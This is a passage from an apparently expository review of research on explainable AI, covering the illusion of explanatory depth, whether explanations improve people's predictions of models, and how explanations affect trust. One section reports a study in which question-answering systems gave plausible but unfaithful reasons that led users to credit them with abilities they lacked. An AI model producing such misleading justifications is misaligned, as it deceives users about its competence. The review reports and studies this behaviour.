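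Other people's knowledge can also make people feel that they understand. People rate their own understanding of a phenomenon higher when they hear that scientists understand it, and also when they have access to the internet. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends this to AI, suggesting that people may believe they know whatever they could easily get by asking a chatbot, and may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one if they regard its source as an authority.

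Expertise offers limited protection against the illusion of understanding. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field of study, but not everyday matters such as how WiFi works. One interpretation is that people's ratings partly reflect what they think they ought to know. A doctor reading an explanation of a diagnostic system may therefore be more prone to the illusion than a patient. Gaviria and Corredor's earlier studies found that people overrated themselves more on topics where knowledge seemed socially desirable. The effect did not appear when they tested 255 students with questions about national history, so this explanation remains uncertain.

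### Can the feeling be a guide?

The philosopher J. D. Trout wrote in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that scientists and laypeople use the sense of understanding as a cue that an explanation is good or correct. But people can get that sense from a wrong explanation and fail to get it from a correct one. A physician who blamed a fever on an excess of bile could feel just as sure as one who blames an infection. Trout defended an objectivist account, on which the quality of an explanation does not depend on how it makes anyone feel.

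De Regt (2004), in *Discussion note*, objected that this view rejects too much. He defended a pragmatic notion of understanding and argued that it matters for knowledge, not just for comfort. Trout replied in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* (2005).

Ylikoski accepts that the feeling of understanding is unreliable but thinks Trout argued for this badly. Trout cited no studies of how people judge explanations and relied instead on a general human tendency towards overconfidence. Other researchers had criticised the methods used to demonstrate that tendency. Rozenblit and Keil's experiments provide better evidence because they concern explanations specifically and don't use those methods.

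Ylikoski also distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding, which people easily confuse. Understanding is an ability. Someone who understands a car engine can repair it, predict what it will do, or say what would have happened if a part had failed, and the more such questions they can answer, the better they understand it. The sense of understanding is an experience that often accompanies this ability but can occur without it. It is still useful, because it gives people the confidence to try something, and the pleasure of satisfied curiosity motivates them to learn. People also rely on it to decide when to stop looking. Full knowledge of anything would take far too long to acquire, so a rough signal that they know enough is better than none.

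This is a good defence of having the feeling, but Trout's central claim still holds: a person cannot tell from the sense of understanding alone whether an explanation is right. Because the feeling also prompts people to stop inquiring, a false sense of understanding is harmful. A loan applicant who finds the bank's explanation satisfying has less reason to ask whether the default on file belongs to someone else.

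Ylikoski cites psychological evidence that people also judge an event more probable once they have a story that explains it. If so, a sentence about why the applicant might default could make a loan officer more confident that the applicant will, even though it adds no evidence to the 60% prediction.

Ylikoski suspects that scientists, too, may mistake their command of a theory that took years to master for an understanding of the world it describes. A data scientist who knows exactly how Shapley values work could make a similar mistake about a model whose Shapley values they have just computed. Ylikoski recommends making explanations more explicit, for instance by stating what contrast they are meant to explain. It is easier to see whether an answer has addressed the question "why was I refused when my colleague on the same salary was accepted?" than the vaguer "why was I refused?" He admits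 that nobody had tested whether such habits improve people's judgement of their own understanding, and research on reading comprehension gives little reason to expect that they do. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, is more hopeful. He agrees that most people's understanding is coarse and full of gaps, and that scientists may not be very different, but points out that science succeeds anyway.

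### Judges, recruiters and doctors

People who complain that they can't see inside an algorithm usually can't see inside a judge either. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, tested whether people merely think they understand human decisions better. In three experiments with about 400 online participants each, they asked how a judge, a recruiter or a radiologist reaches a decision, or how an algorithm doing the same job does. Half the participants rated their understanding straight away. The others first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they didn't know something. The average ratings, from 1 to 7, were:

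| Decision-maker | Rated straight away | Rated after explaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge assessing risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter assessing video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist reading scans | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

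Participants clearly felt at first that they understood the humans better than the algorithms, but explaining removed most of this difference. The gap between their ratings for the judge and the algorithm shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19, although they still rated their understanding of recruiters 0.80 points higher. The instruction to write "GAP" may have encouraged people to notice what they didn't know, but participants in the algorithm groups received it too. A more serious problem is that ratings for the algorithms started lower and so had less room to fall.

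Bonezzi and colleagues think the illusion arises partly because people project their own thinking onto others. Someone who imagines how *they* would judge a defendant assumes that a judge does much the same, but is less inclined to assume this of software. To test this, the researchers recruited another 400 participants and told some that ordinary people find it easy to assess a defendant's risk, and the rest that people find it very difficult. Those told it was easy felt that they understood their own judgement better, and they also had a larger illusion about the judge. Their ratings of how well they understood the judge fell by 1.38 points after they tried to explain the process, compared with 0.48 among those told it was difficult (*d* = 0.52, a medium-sized effect). The message made no significant difference to the illusion about the algorithm. Participants' ratings of how well they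 understood their own judgement also correlated more strongly with their ratings for the judge (0.76) than with those for the algorithm (0.48).

Another experiment tried to reduce projection by having some participants first write about how they differed from a radiologist. When they then tried to explain the radiologist's work, their ratings of their own understanding fell by 0.36 points, compared with 1.06 for participants who had not done the writing. Writing about how they differed from an algorithm had no significant effect. Together, these two experiments are stronger evidence for projection than the correlations alone, because in both the researchers changed the supposed cause and the illusion changed too.

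Some of the illusion remained even when Bonezzi and colleagues disrupted projection, so it probably has other causes too. In one experiment, they found that illusory understanding led people to trust human decisions more than algorithmic ones. But they note that it can also have the opposite effect, because people may project their own biases, including ones they are unaware of. Someone inclined to favour people like themselves may expect a human recruiter to do the same, and so trust an algorithm more. The researchers also ask whether the law demands more openness from algorithms than from people because people wrongly believe they already understand each other. Others dispute the charge that this is a double standard.

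### Explaining an algorithm that checks moles

Participants in those experiments had no information about how either decision-maker worked. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) gave their participants some in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*. They ran five preregistered experiments, meaning that they recorded their plans in advance, with 2,699 participants in total. The experiments were about medical decisions, such as whether a mole is cancerous. Here too, people overrated their understanding of doctors' decisions. They felt that they understood doctors better than algorithms, which made them more reluctant to use an algorithm.

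In the last two experiments, some participants saw a brief visual explanation of how the doctor or algorithm reaches a diagnosis. One explanation of the algorithm was a simple flow chart. It showed that the patient photographs a mole and the algorithm compares the photograph with a library of moles known to be harmless or cancerous. The algorithm classes the mole as low risk if it looks more like the harmless ones and as high risk if it looks more like the cancerous ones.

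In one of these experiments, the explanation raised people's felt understanding of the algorithm from 4.20 to 5.71 on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to use it from 4.61 to 5.31. Both ratings rose only slightly for the doctor, and the preference for the doctor disappeared. In the other experiment, felt understanding of the algorithm rose from 4.50 to 5.92 and willingness to use it from 4.66 to 5.49. Participants now felt that they understood the algorithm and the doctor almost equally well, but they still preferred the doctor by 0.58 points, about half the original gap. Feeling unable to understand the algorithm therefore only partly explains their reluctance to use it.

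Cadario and colleagues then tested a shorter explanation on the public with Google adverts for a real skin cancer app. One advert described the algorithm as checking whether moles were cancerous. The other included the explanation, describing the algorithm as comparing the moles' shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. Google displayed the adverts 14,013 times over five days. People clicked on 3.29% of the displays without the explanation and 6.36% of those with it, which roughly doubled the odds of a click (*d* = 0.38).

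A few words in the advert had a substantial effect on clicks, but clicks measure interest rather than use. The words also contained very little information. A patient could not learn from the flow chart or the advert how often the algorithm misses a cancer, or which kinds of mole it tends to get wrong. The same sentence could accurately describe an excellent algorithm or a dangerous one, and might attract people to both.

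Later studies in China support the main pattern in a different setting. In *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI*, Gong, Tang and Peng (2024) compared pharmacists with robots that prepare drugs for infusion. They told 200 hospital patients that the two performed about equally well, and 187 chose the pharmacists. In an experiment with another 130 people, participants rated their understanding of the pharmacists' work at 5.24 out of 7 on average and of the robots' work at 4.41, and they trusted the pharmacists more. Differences in felt understanding statistically accounted for about three-fifths of the difference in trust. People who already trusted pharmacists may have felt that they understood them, so this doesn't prove that understanding produced the trust. Also, one of the three questions about understanding asked how well people understood the *efficacy* of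 the service, which is close to asking whether it works.

Gong and colleagues also tested what the 130 participants actually knew, using three questions with three options each. Random guessing would give one correct answer on average. Participants averaged 1.14 on the pharmacists and 0.95 on the robots.

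## Does the feeling of understanding match what people can do?

Chromik and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether AI explanations produce an illusion of explanatory depth. They adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to a fictional lending platform, where participants played private lenders trying to work out how a model predicted default risk. A spreadsheet showed 16 loan requests with the predicted risk of each. Values that raised the prediction were shaded red and those that lowered it blue, with stronger colours for larger effects. Participants could also load new requests, or invent a borrower and see what the model predicted.

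Forty people recruited through a university took part over video calls with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers did the study alone online. The online group began by looking at the predictions without any explanation. Both groups then explored the explanations, wrote down how they thought the model worked, took an eight-question test and saw their results. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage:

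| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Saw predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| Explored the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Wrote their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Took the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Saw their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online group feel that they understood the model better, but by the end they rated their understanding lower than before they had seen any explanation. The final ratings of 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group were lower than their ratings just after exploring the explanations.

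On average, the moderated group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with about 1.9 expected from guessing. Both groups had learned something, but only enough to get about one more answer right than by guessing. The scoring was strict, since most questions asked which 20-point band the predicted risk fell in, and choosing the neighbouring band counted as wrong. Still, a rating of 4 meant people thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and people who did know it would probably have scored higher.

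Taking the test did not lower the average rating in either group. People could get most of the questions wrong without noticing, and many revised their opinion only when they saw the model's answers. Writing an explanation lowered ratings in the moderated group, which spent an average of 11 minutes on it. The online group, which spent less than seven minutes, hardly changed its ratings.

Six participants in moderated sessions thought aloud as they worked. They all noticed that features interact, but often misjudged how strongly. Some remembered simple rules, such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high risk", and missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered.

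Since everybody saw the explanations before the test, the study can't show whether the explanations improved the scores. People who had seen only the predictions might have done just as well.

### Predicting an AI from a heat map

Most explanation methods only approximate the model, and users can't tell how closely. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, using a simulated AI whose decision rule they had chosen. They showed 200 people wavy curves and asked them to predict whether the AI would put each one in class A or class B. Curves in class A had an added peak, and curves in class B had an added valley. The rest of each curve wandered at random and had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to find by eye.

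A heat map highlighted part of the curve as the basis for the AI's decision. It didn't show whether to look for a peak or a valley, so participants had to learn that by guessing the AI's decisions for 20 practice curves and seeing its answer after each guess. They then predicted its decisions for another 20 curves without feedback. For one group, the heat map covered exactly the right region. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways, so it overlapped the region by only 85%, 70% or 55% but looked just as convincing.

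After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. The results were:

| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the data fit anything from no loss to a loss of about 15 percentage points. Lowering overlap from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, perhaps because people at 70% were already close to guessing.

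Of the 51 participants with fully correct maps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions correctly, while many of the others did little better than chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. In this task, people needed a fairly accurate explanation to do well, but many did poorly even with a perfect one.

### Why the ratings barely tracked accuracy

In the group with correct maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The share was 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55% overlap. Between the best maps and the worst, participants' advantage over guessing fell by almost nine-tenths, but the share who felt that they understood fell by just over a third.

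Participants rated five statements about the explanations, including one about their own understanding. Averaged across the four groups, no rating correlated with accuracy above 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The ratings correlated much more strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83), so they may largely reflect a general impression of the explanations.

Part of the reason is that most of the differences between people's scores in the 70% and 55% overlap groups were probably due to luck, which self-ratings could not have tracked. If everyone in a group had tossed a coin for each answer, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The actual standard deviations were 13 points at 70% overlap and 12.5 at 55%.

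That doesn't explain the result at 85% overlap. Scores varied more there and some people did well, yet most of the correlations were still close to zero. The ratings tracked accuracy to some extent only when the maps were fully correct, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.43, and even then mainly among people who got at least 16 answers right. All these correlations are imprecise because each group had only about 50 people.

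Participants also had few signs that they had misunderstood. A shifted heat map looks like a correct one, and someone with a completely wrong theory still gets about half of the practice curves right, which is easy to mistake for partial understanding. They also got no feedback during the test. Baer and colleagues conclude that self-ratings may be least informative where they matter most, because the ratings revealed little about the people who predicted badly.

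### Good predictions from the wrong rule

Of the 23 people who did best with correct maps, only 12 described the right pattern. Nine described something else, such as the curve's overall trend, and two said they had found no pattern. Guessing can't explain their high scores, because fewer than one person in a hundred would get 16 or more answers right that way.

These participants may have learned to recognise the shapes without being able to describe them. They may also have learned how to use the highlighting without forming a correct idea of how the AI made its decisions. Some of the mismatch may arise because short written answers are hard to classify. Two researchers classified the answers separately and agreed on 86.5% of them before discussing the rest.

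At 85% overlap, nine of the 17 people who described the right pattern still got fewer than 16 predictions right. Knowing that the AI uses peaks and valleys is less useful when the map highlights areas slightly to one side of them. Another 23 people, across all four groups, mentioned only the highlighted areas and not the curve itself.

### Crediting a system with abilities it lacks

Explanations can also mislead people about what a system can do. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, studied systems that answer questions about pictures and explain each answer in a sentence. For half of the items, the system received a greyscale picture while participants saw the colour version. The researchers used only items that the system got right in colour and wrong in greyscale.

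Eighty people saw only the system's answers, and another 80 also saw its reasons. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its overall competence and its ability to recognise colours, shapes and materials and to understand the scene. People who saw the reasons gave higher ratings for colour recognition on greyscale items. Depending on the system and the type of picture, their average ratings were between 1.93 and 2.36, compared with between 1.69 and 1.84 for people who saw only the answers. If the reasons had exposed the fault, these ratings should have been no higher. People who saw the reasons also rated every other ability higher.

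All these ratings are low, so participants noticed that the answers were wrong. But the reasons raised their ratings of an ability that the system could not have been using. When asked what season a picture showed, one system answered "fall" because the trees were green and the grass was dry. It had no colour information, but could guess that trees are green. Someone looking at green trees would conclude that the system could see the colour too. The reason was plausible but not faithful, and participants couldn't have discovered this from the screen. The systems were small research models, and later experiments have tested the reasoning traces of more capable ones.

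### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People can misunderstand an explanation even when it is accurate. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) used only simple, transparent models that predict disease risk, so that unfaithful explanations could not cause any misunderstanding. Each of their 200 participants saw four kinds of explanation: a chart of each feature's overall importance, a map of how the prediction changed as two features varied, a counterfactual, and the model itself as an equation or a decision tree.

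For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to settle one statement but not the other. For example, one statement about the importance chart was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk. The right answer was "cannot infer", because the chart showed how much the model relied on these features but not whether higher values raised or lowered the predicted risk.

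When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85% of participants answered correctly with the map, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. When it did not, participants did best with the counterfactual, but only 39% recognised that they couldn't infer the answer. Participants chose "cannot infer" about 1.9 times on average, although it was the right answer to four of the eight statements.

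People found the map and the importance chart easiest and read them most accurately, but these were also among the explanations they most often over-interpreted. For the importance chart and the full model, participants who wrongly thought they could judge the unsettled statement were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't. The comparison between kinds of explanation is less certain, because participants judged only one statement of each type per explanation and some statements may have been harder than others.

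The full models were simulatable in Lipton's sense, meaning that a person could work through them by hand. Yet half the participants misjudged a statement they could have checked using only the equation or tree. They may have lacked the skill or patience to use the information they had.

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second explanation to answer the question that people tend to wrongly assume the first one answers. This avoids having to list everything the first explanation leaves out, which would be a very long list. For example, if a chart shows cholesterol as the largest contributor to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack, the patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol would be enough. A counterfactual could show that a smaller change to both blood pressure and exercise would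 alter the prediction. On its own, the counterfactual might suggest that blood pressure and exercise matter most, but the chart shows that cholesterol contributes more.

The proposal describes what a second explanation Y adds to a first explanation X as

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

where H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y and I(X; Y) is the amount that the two share. The best pair has a little overlap, so that readers can connect the explanations, but not so much that the second is redundant. The formula is more of a guide than a measurement, because the paper suggests only rough ways to estimate H, such as the length of an explanation. It also reports no test with users.

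Later research suggests that a second explanation isn't enough. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people for *Explanation Navigator* and found that they often made up an answer when an explanation did not contain one. For instance, they treated a curve showing how the prediction changes with one feature as evidence of how important that feature was. Giving them more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct them, since people who think they already have the answer have little reason to keep looking.

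The researchers then built a chatbot that tells users when the current explanation can't answer a question, and why, before offering one that can. In an online study with 316 participants, the chatbot made people significantly better at recognising which conclusions an explanation did not support.

### When explanations help

Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, found no significant effect of explanations on either felt or tested understanding. Their 271 participants saw a system choose a restaurant for five friends, each of whom had rated ten restaurants. The system used one of three rules: pick the restaurant with the highest total rating, the one whose lowest rating was highest ("least misery"), or the one with the most ratings above 3 ("approval voting"). Some participants saw only the recommendation, others also got a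 sentence explaining it, and others got the sentence and a bar chart. After six practice rounds, they answered three kinds of test question:

| Explanation | Predict the recommendation | Find a change that would alter it | Judge whether it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 52% | 82% |
| Sentence | 81% | 54% | 91% |
| Sentence and chart | 74% | 53% | 84% |

People who got only the sentence did slightly better on every task, but the overall difference could easily be chance. Every group could see all the friends' ratings and the system's choice, so many people could probably work out the rule. The system's rule made more difference than the explanation. People scored significantly higher with least misery than with approval voting, but they *felt* they understood the highest-total rule significantly better than approval voting.

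Informative explanations did help in an experiment about when Americans should start claiming their state pension. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) gave 189 people ten practice cases and showed them the best claiming age after each. One group also received explanations containing new information, another received empty explanations that only restated what they already knew, and a third received none. In ten more cases without help, the group with informative explanations made smaller errors than the group with empty ones, but not significantly smaller errors than the group with none. It also earned larger bonuses for accuracy than both other groups.

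Participants found the informative and empty explanations equally satisfying, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the difference. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding text written by a language model to charts made people feel they understood more, but this does not show that they could do more. The pension study is limited because it tested whether people could find the best claiming age, not whether they understood an AI system.

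*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) did test people's understanding of a model. The experiment compared no explanation with feature importance scores, counterfactuals that gave single values, and counterfactuals that gave ranges. Only the counterfactuals with ranges significantly improved both how well people understood the model and how much trust they showed in it, possibly because a range covers many similar cases while a single value covers just one.

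Interaction can also help people understand a model. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes a study by Cheng and colleagues in which 199 people tried to understand a model that predicts graduate admissions. Those with an interactive display understood it better than those with a static one. Showing people the model's inner workings also improved their test results, but it didn't make them feel that they understood the model better, so the feeling of understanding can also lag behind ability.

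In the successful cases, people got information they needed for the test and could not easily have worked out themselves. Baer and colleagues' correct heat maps also provided such information, by showing people where to look in a curve that was otherwise hard to read. Several of the studies also let people practise with feedback or explore how the output changed, but these opportunities don't guarantee good scores. Chromik and colleagues' participants could invent borrowers and see the predictions, yet the online group spent less than four minutes exploring on average and scored poorly.

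### Is prediction an adequate test of understanding?

Most of these studies rely at least partly on forward simulation. Baer and colleagues defend it as a minimal requirement because an explanation that can't help people predict a simple AI in a controlled experiment is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. But they treat prediction as only one of several abilities that make up understanding. Some participants predicted well while describing the wrong pattern, so accurate prediction alone doesn't show that someone understands the AI.

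A person can also predict most of a model's decisions while being wrong about the one that matters to them. Suppose a bank lends to people whose predicted risk of default is below 35%. A customer believes that the effects of a bad credit record, a low income and owning property simply add up, as in model A. The bank actually uses model B, in which income matters only for people with a bad record. The customer correctly predicts the bank's decision for seven of the eight possible combinations of these features. The exception is people with a bad record, a higher income and property, whose risk is 40% in model A but 30% in model B.

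Only one applicant in twelve belongs to this group, so the customer would score about 92% on a random sample. But they would wrongly tell the refused applicant that earning more wouldn't help. A test needs to include cases like this, where plausible theories about the model make different predictions.

Scores also depend on what people can see during the test. Baer and colleagues left the heat map on the screen, so their test partly measured how well people could read it. Chromik and colleagues asked about borrowers without showing the feature contributions. If the contributions had been visible, participants could have added them up and got every risk prediction right without understanding the model.

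Knowledge of the subject can inflate scores too. Anyone might guess that a bad credit record raises the predicted risk, even without an explanation. Baer and colleagues describe earlier image studies in which people often succeeded despite poor heat maps, probably because they recognised what was in the picture. Abstract curves avoid this problem but are less realistic. The simulated AI followed one simple rule and never made a mistake, so the experiment could not test whether people would notice a bad rule.

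A single score can also hide large differences between abilities. In Waterschoot and colleagues' study, participants correctly predicted about three-quarters of the recommendations, but when asked for a change that would alter the outcome, they found one only about half the time. The second ability is more useful to someone refused a loan. Finding a change also took about twice as long as predicting a recommendation, perhaps because participants had to work through several predictions to answer one question.

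Finally, an explanation can be useful even if people score poorly when asked to predict the system's outputs. Chromik and colleagues accept that people will probably never be able to predict the behaviour of complex models correctly. A doctor may be unable to predict most of a diagnostic system's outputs but still know that it often misreads scans from one type of machine. This knowledge would barely raise the doctor's score on a forward simulation test that used ordinary scans, but it is what they need to decide when to overrule the system.

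## Do explanations raise trust?

People tend to report more trust in AI systems that come with explanations, but the tendency is weak and varies widely between studies. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). They call this "moderate" in their summary but "weak" in their results, where they follow a convention that classes correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 as weak.

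The correlation is better described as weak, since differences in explainability statistically account for about 4% of the differences in trust. If a correlation of this size came from an experiment with two equal groups, a random person who saw an explanation would trust the system more than a random person who didn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

The narrow confidence interval applies only to the average correlation. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences rather than chance. Their figures imply that the true correlation usually lies between 0 and 0.4, depending on the setting. A designer therefore can't tell from the average whether adding an explanation will have no effect or twice the average effect.

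Atf and Lewis don't test what produces these differences. They count how many studies used each kind of model, explanation and display, but don't compare the studies' results. Their analysis therefore doesn't show whether the 25 studies with written explanations found more trust than the 40 with interactive dashboards.

The positive average is unlikely to be a fluke because it pools so many studies. Sixty of them used questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. But the average doesn't show which kind of trust increased, because it doesn't separate the kinds that Lipton distinguished, such as confidence in a model's accuracy and a feeling of ease.

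Researchers' definitions vary too. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 more recent studies. Twelve gave no definition of trust, and the other 21 took theirs from nine sources. The most common definition treats trust as an attitude, roughly the belief that a system will help people achieve their goals. Another treats it as a willingness to be vulnerable to what the system does. A patient could believe that a diagnostic system is usually right and still refuse to let it decide. Twenty of the studies concerned explanations, with mixed results. For example, heat maps increased trust in some difficult visual tasks, while other explanations had no effect or mainly added mental effort.

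The correlation also doesn't establish that explanations cause trust. Researchers can decide at random who sees an explanation, or ask users of a single system how explainable they find it and how much they trust it. With the second method, people who already like the system may rate it highly on both. Atf and Lewis do not report separate results for the two methods.

### Adding written explanations to charts

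*Can AI Help Explain AI?* avoids this last problem because the researchers controlled when people saw an explanation. They showed 128 people seven charts, including a heat map of a faulty circuit board and a ranking of the features behind a credit-risk model. Participants saw all the charts alone in one half of the experiment and beside explanations written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol in the other half, in random order. Each time, they rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with one statement about understanding the model and one about trusting its prediction.

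With the text, the average rating for understanding rose by 0.35 points, from 3.61 to 3.96, and the average for trust rose by 0.26, from 3.76 to 4.01 (the averages are rounded). Both ratings rose for all seven charts, although the gain in trust for one chart could easily be due to chance. People who seldom used explanation tools gained the most. Only 75 participants passed all the checks for attention and honesty, but their results were much the same. An earlier study with 63 people and an older language model found similar gains.

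The researchers had predicted that the text would raise trust by raising perceived understanding. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that goes along with some intermediate factor and a part that doesn't:

1. They calculated how much each participant's average rating of understanding changed when the text was there. The mean change was 0.351 points.
2. They did the same for trust, where the mean change was 0.255.
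3. They compared participants with one another. If one person's understanding rose by a point more than another's, their trust typically rose by 0.682 points more.
4. They multiplied the change in understanding by this last figure: 0.351 × 0.682 = 0.239. This is the indirect effect, the gain in trust that would be expected from the gain in understanding alone.

That leaves 0.016 of the 0.255 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. To see how precisely they had estimated the indirect effect, the researchers drew 10,000 new samples from their participants and recalculated it for each one. It fell between 0.115 and 0.380 in 95% of the samples.

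The researchers controlled only the text, not how well people felt they understood, so the link between understanding and trust in the third step is still just a correlation. It doesn't show that understanding made people trust the system. Fluent writing may simply give people a better impression of the whole system, which both ratings then reflect. People whose impression improved the most would show the largest gains on both ratings, and the gain in trust would appear to come from understanding even if understanding had no influence on it. Baer and colleagues' participants may also have rated heat maps by their overall impression. Trust could also have increased people's sense of understanding.

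To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to change understanding without changing anything else that might affect trust. The text in this experiment also changed a lot of other things. The language model was instructed to end by describing how the system helps users, and to mention any improvements in accuracy. The text beside the circuit board therefore reported that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. This is a good reason to trust the system, but a reader can accept it without understanding how the model works. The circuit board was also one of the two charts with the largest gains in trust, though the differences between charts could be due to chance.

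### Explaining a disappointing result

An average can also hide that an explanation matters to some people and not to others. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied an online course in which students graded each other's essays and an algorithm corrected the grades for harsh, lenient or unreliable graders. He randomly assigned 103 students to three levels of transparency. Students at the low level saw only their final grade. Those at the medium level also read that the algorithm had adjusted the grade for their graders' bias and accuracy. Those at the high level saw all of this plus the original peer grades and the adjustments.

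The students had also graded their own essays, so Kizilcec could identify those who had expected a better grade. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 6, was:

| Transparency | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Transparency had no significant overall effect on trust, but it changed how much trust depended on the grade. Disappointed students trusted the system much less than satisfied students did at low and high transparency, but about as much at medium transparency. Kizilcec suggests that people who get what they expected have little reason to study how the system works, while disappointed people look for a justification and can accept a bad result if the procedure seems fair. Seeing the original grades may have confused them or reminded them how unfair the result felt.

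Kizilcec concludes that designers should offer neither too little transparency nor too much, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. At the low level, satisfied students reported 1.16 points more trust than disappointed students. This gap disappeared at the medium level, partly because disappointed students reported more trust and partly because satisfied students reported less. With 103 students divided among six groups, either change could be partly due to chance. Students at the high level also received a different kind of information as well as more of it, and a student who saw one unusually low grade among the original grades had a new reason to complain. Finally, one of the four questions in the trust score was about how well students understood the grading. They understood it less well at the high level than at the medium level, so some of the apparent loss of trust may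 have been confusion.

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) also linked trust to expectations in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*. They asked 218 people to assess six job applicants from their CVs and an AI system's suitability scores. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Participants reported more trust when the scores were accurate, and in a mediation analysis, violated expectations accounted for this difference. This finding is more tentative because the researchers gave expectations this central role only after registering their plans. Half of the participants also saw explanations, which the researchers thought might alert them to scores that didn't fit the CV. The explanations didn't do this, and people who saw them corrected the inaccurate scores less.

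The same information can have opposite effects on different users. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), when a system for detecting emotions was made more transparent, some users thought it more accurate and others thought it less accurate.

### Doctors and users of health apps

The few studies of clinicians are as mixed as the rest, although clinicians might be expected to react more consistently because they can compare an explanation with their own training. Rosenbacke and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, screened 778 papers published up to March 2023 and found ten that measured how explanations affect clinicians' trust. Five reported an increase, two reported that trust could go up or down depending on the explanation, and three found no effect or reached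 no conclusion.

This count is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. One of the ten studies had two participants, and one of the five favourable studies didn't clearly report how many participants it had. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten.

The studies also measured different things. In the largest, with 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who found a system's results easier to understand were more inclined to trust it, which is again only a correlation. In another, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed, but people can be wrong about what influenced them. In a third, 223 doctors saw X-rays with or without marks explaining the advice. The marks made no meaningful difference to the doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses, so the review counts the study as showing no effect on trust.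 But doctors who weren't radiologists made more accurate diagnoses with the marks. An explanation can evidently be useful without raising trust, at least when researchers measure trust by doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses.

In interviews, some physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs said they skipped explanations that were long, repetitive or irrelevant to the case. Others looked at explanations only to confirm what they had already decided.

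Many ordinary users don't seem to want an AI system's reasoning explained. For *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth* (2025), Ryan, Hogg and colleagues interviewed 21 users of health apps in 2022. Several said they didn't need to know why an app recommended something. One was content "as long as the actions and recommendations don't seem ridiculous". Others pointed out that people can't always explain their own intuitions. They did want to know which personal data the app used, and said they would trust an app more if a doctor or a regulator had endorsed it.

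Atf and Lewis describe a case in Vienna where residents worked with researchers on a tool for calculating their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed explanations of the calculations, but trusted the tool mainly because researchers, not a company, had made it.

Interviews can show what people think matters to them, but not how they would react to an actual explanation. Ryan and colleagues' participants were also young, between 20 and 36, and mostly had everyday wellness apps in mind. Judging a recommendation by whether it seems reasonable works well enough for a suggestion to go for a walk, but badly for a diagnosis, because a wrong diagnosis can sound reasonable to a patient.

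### Explanations that contain no information

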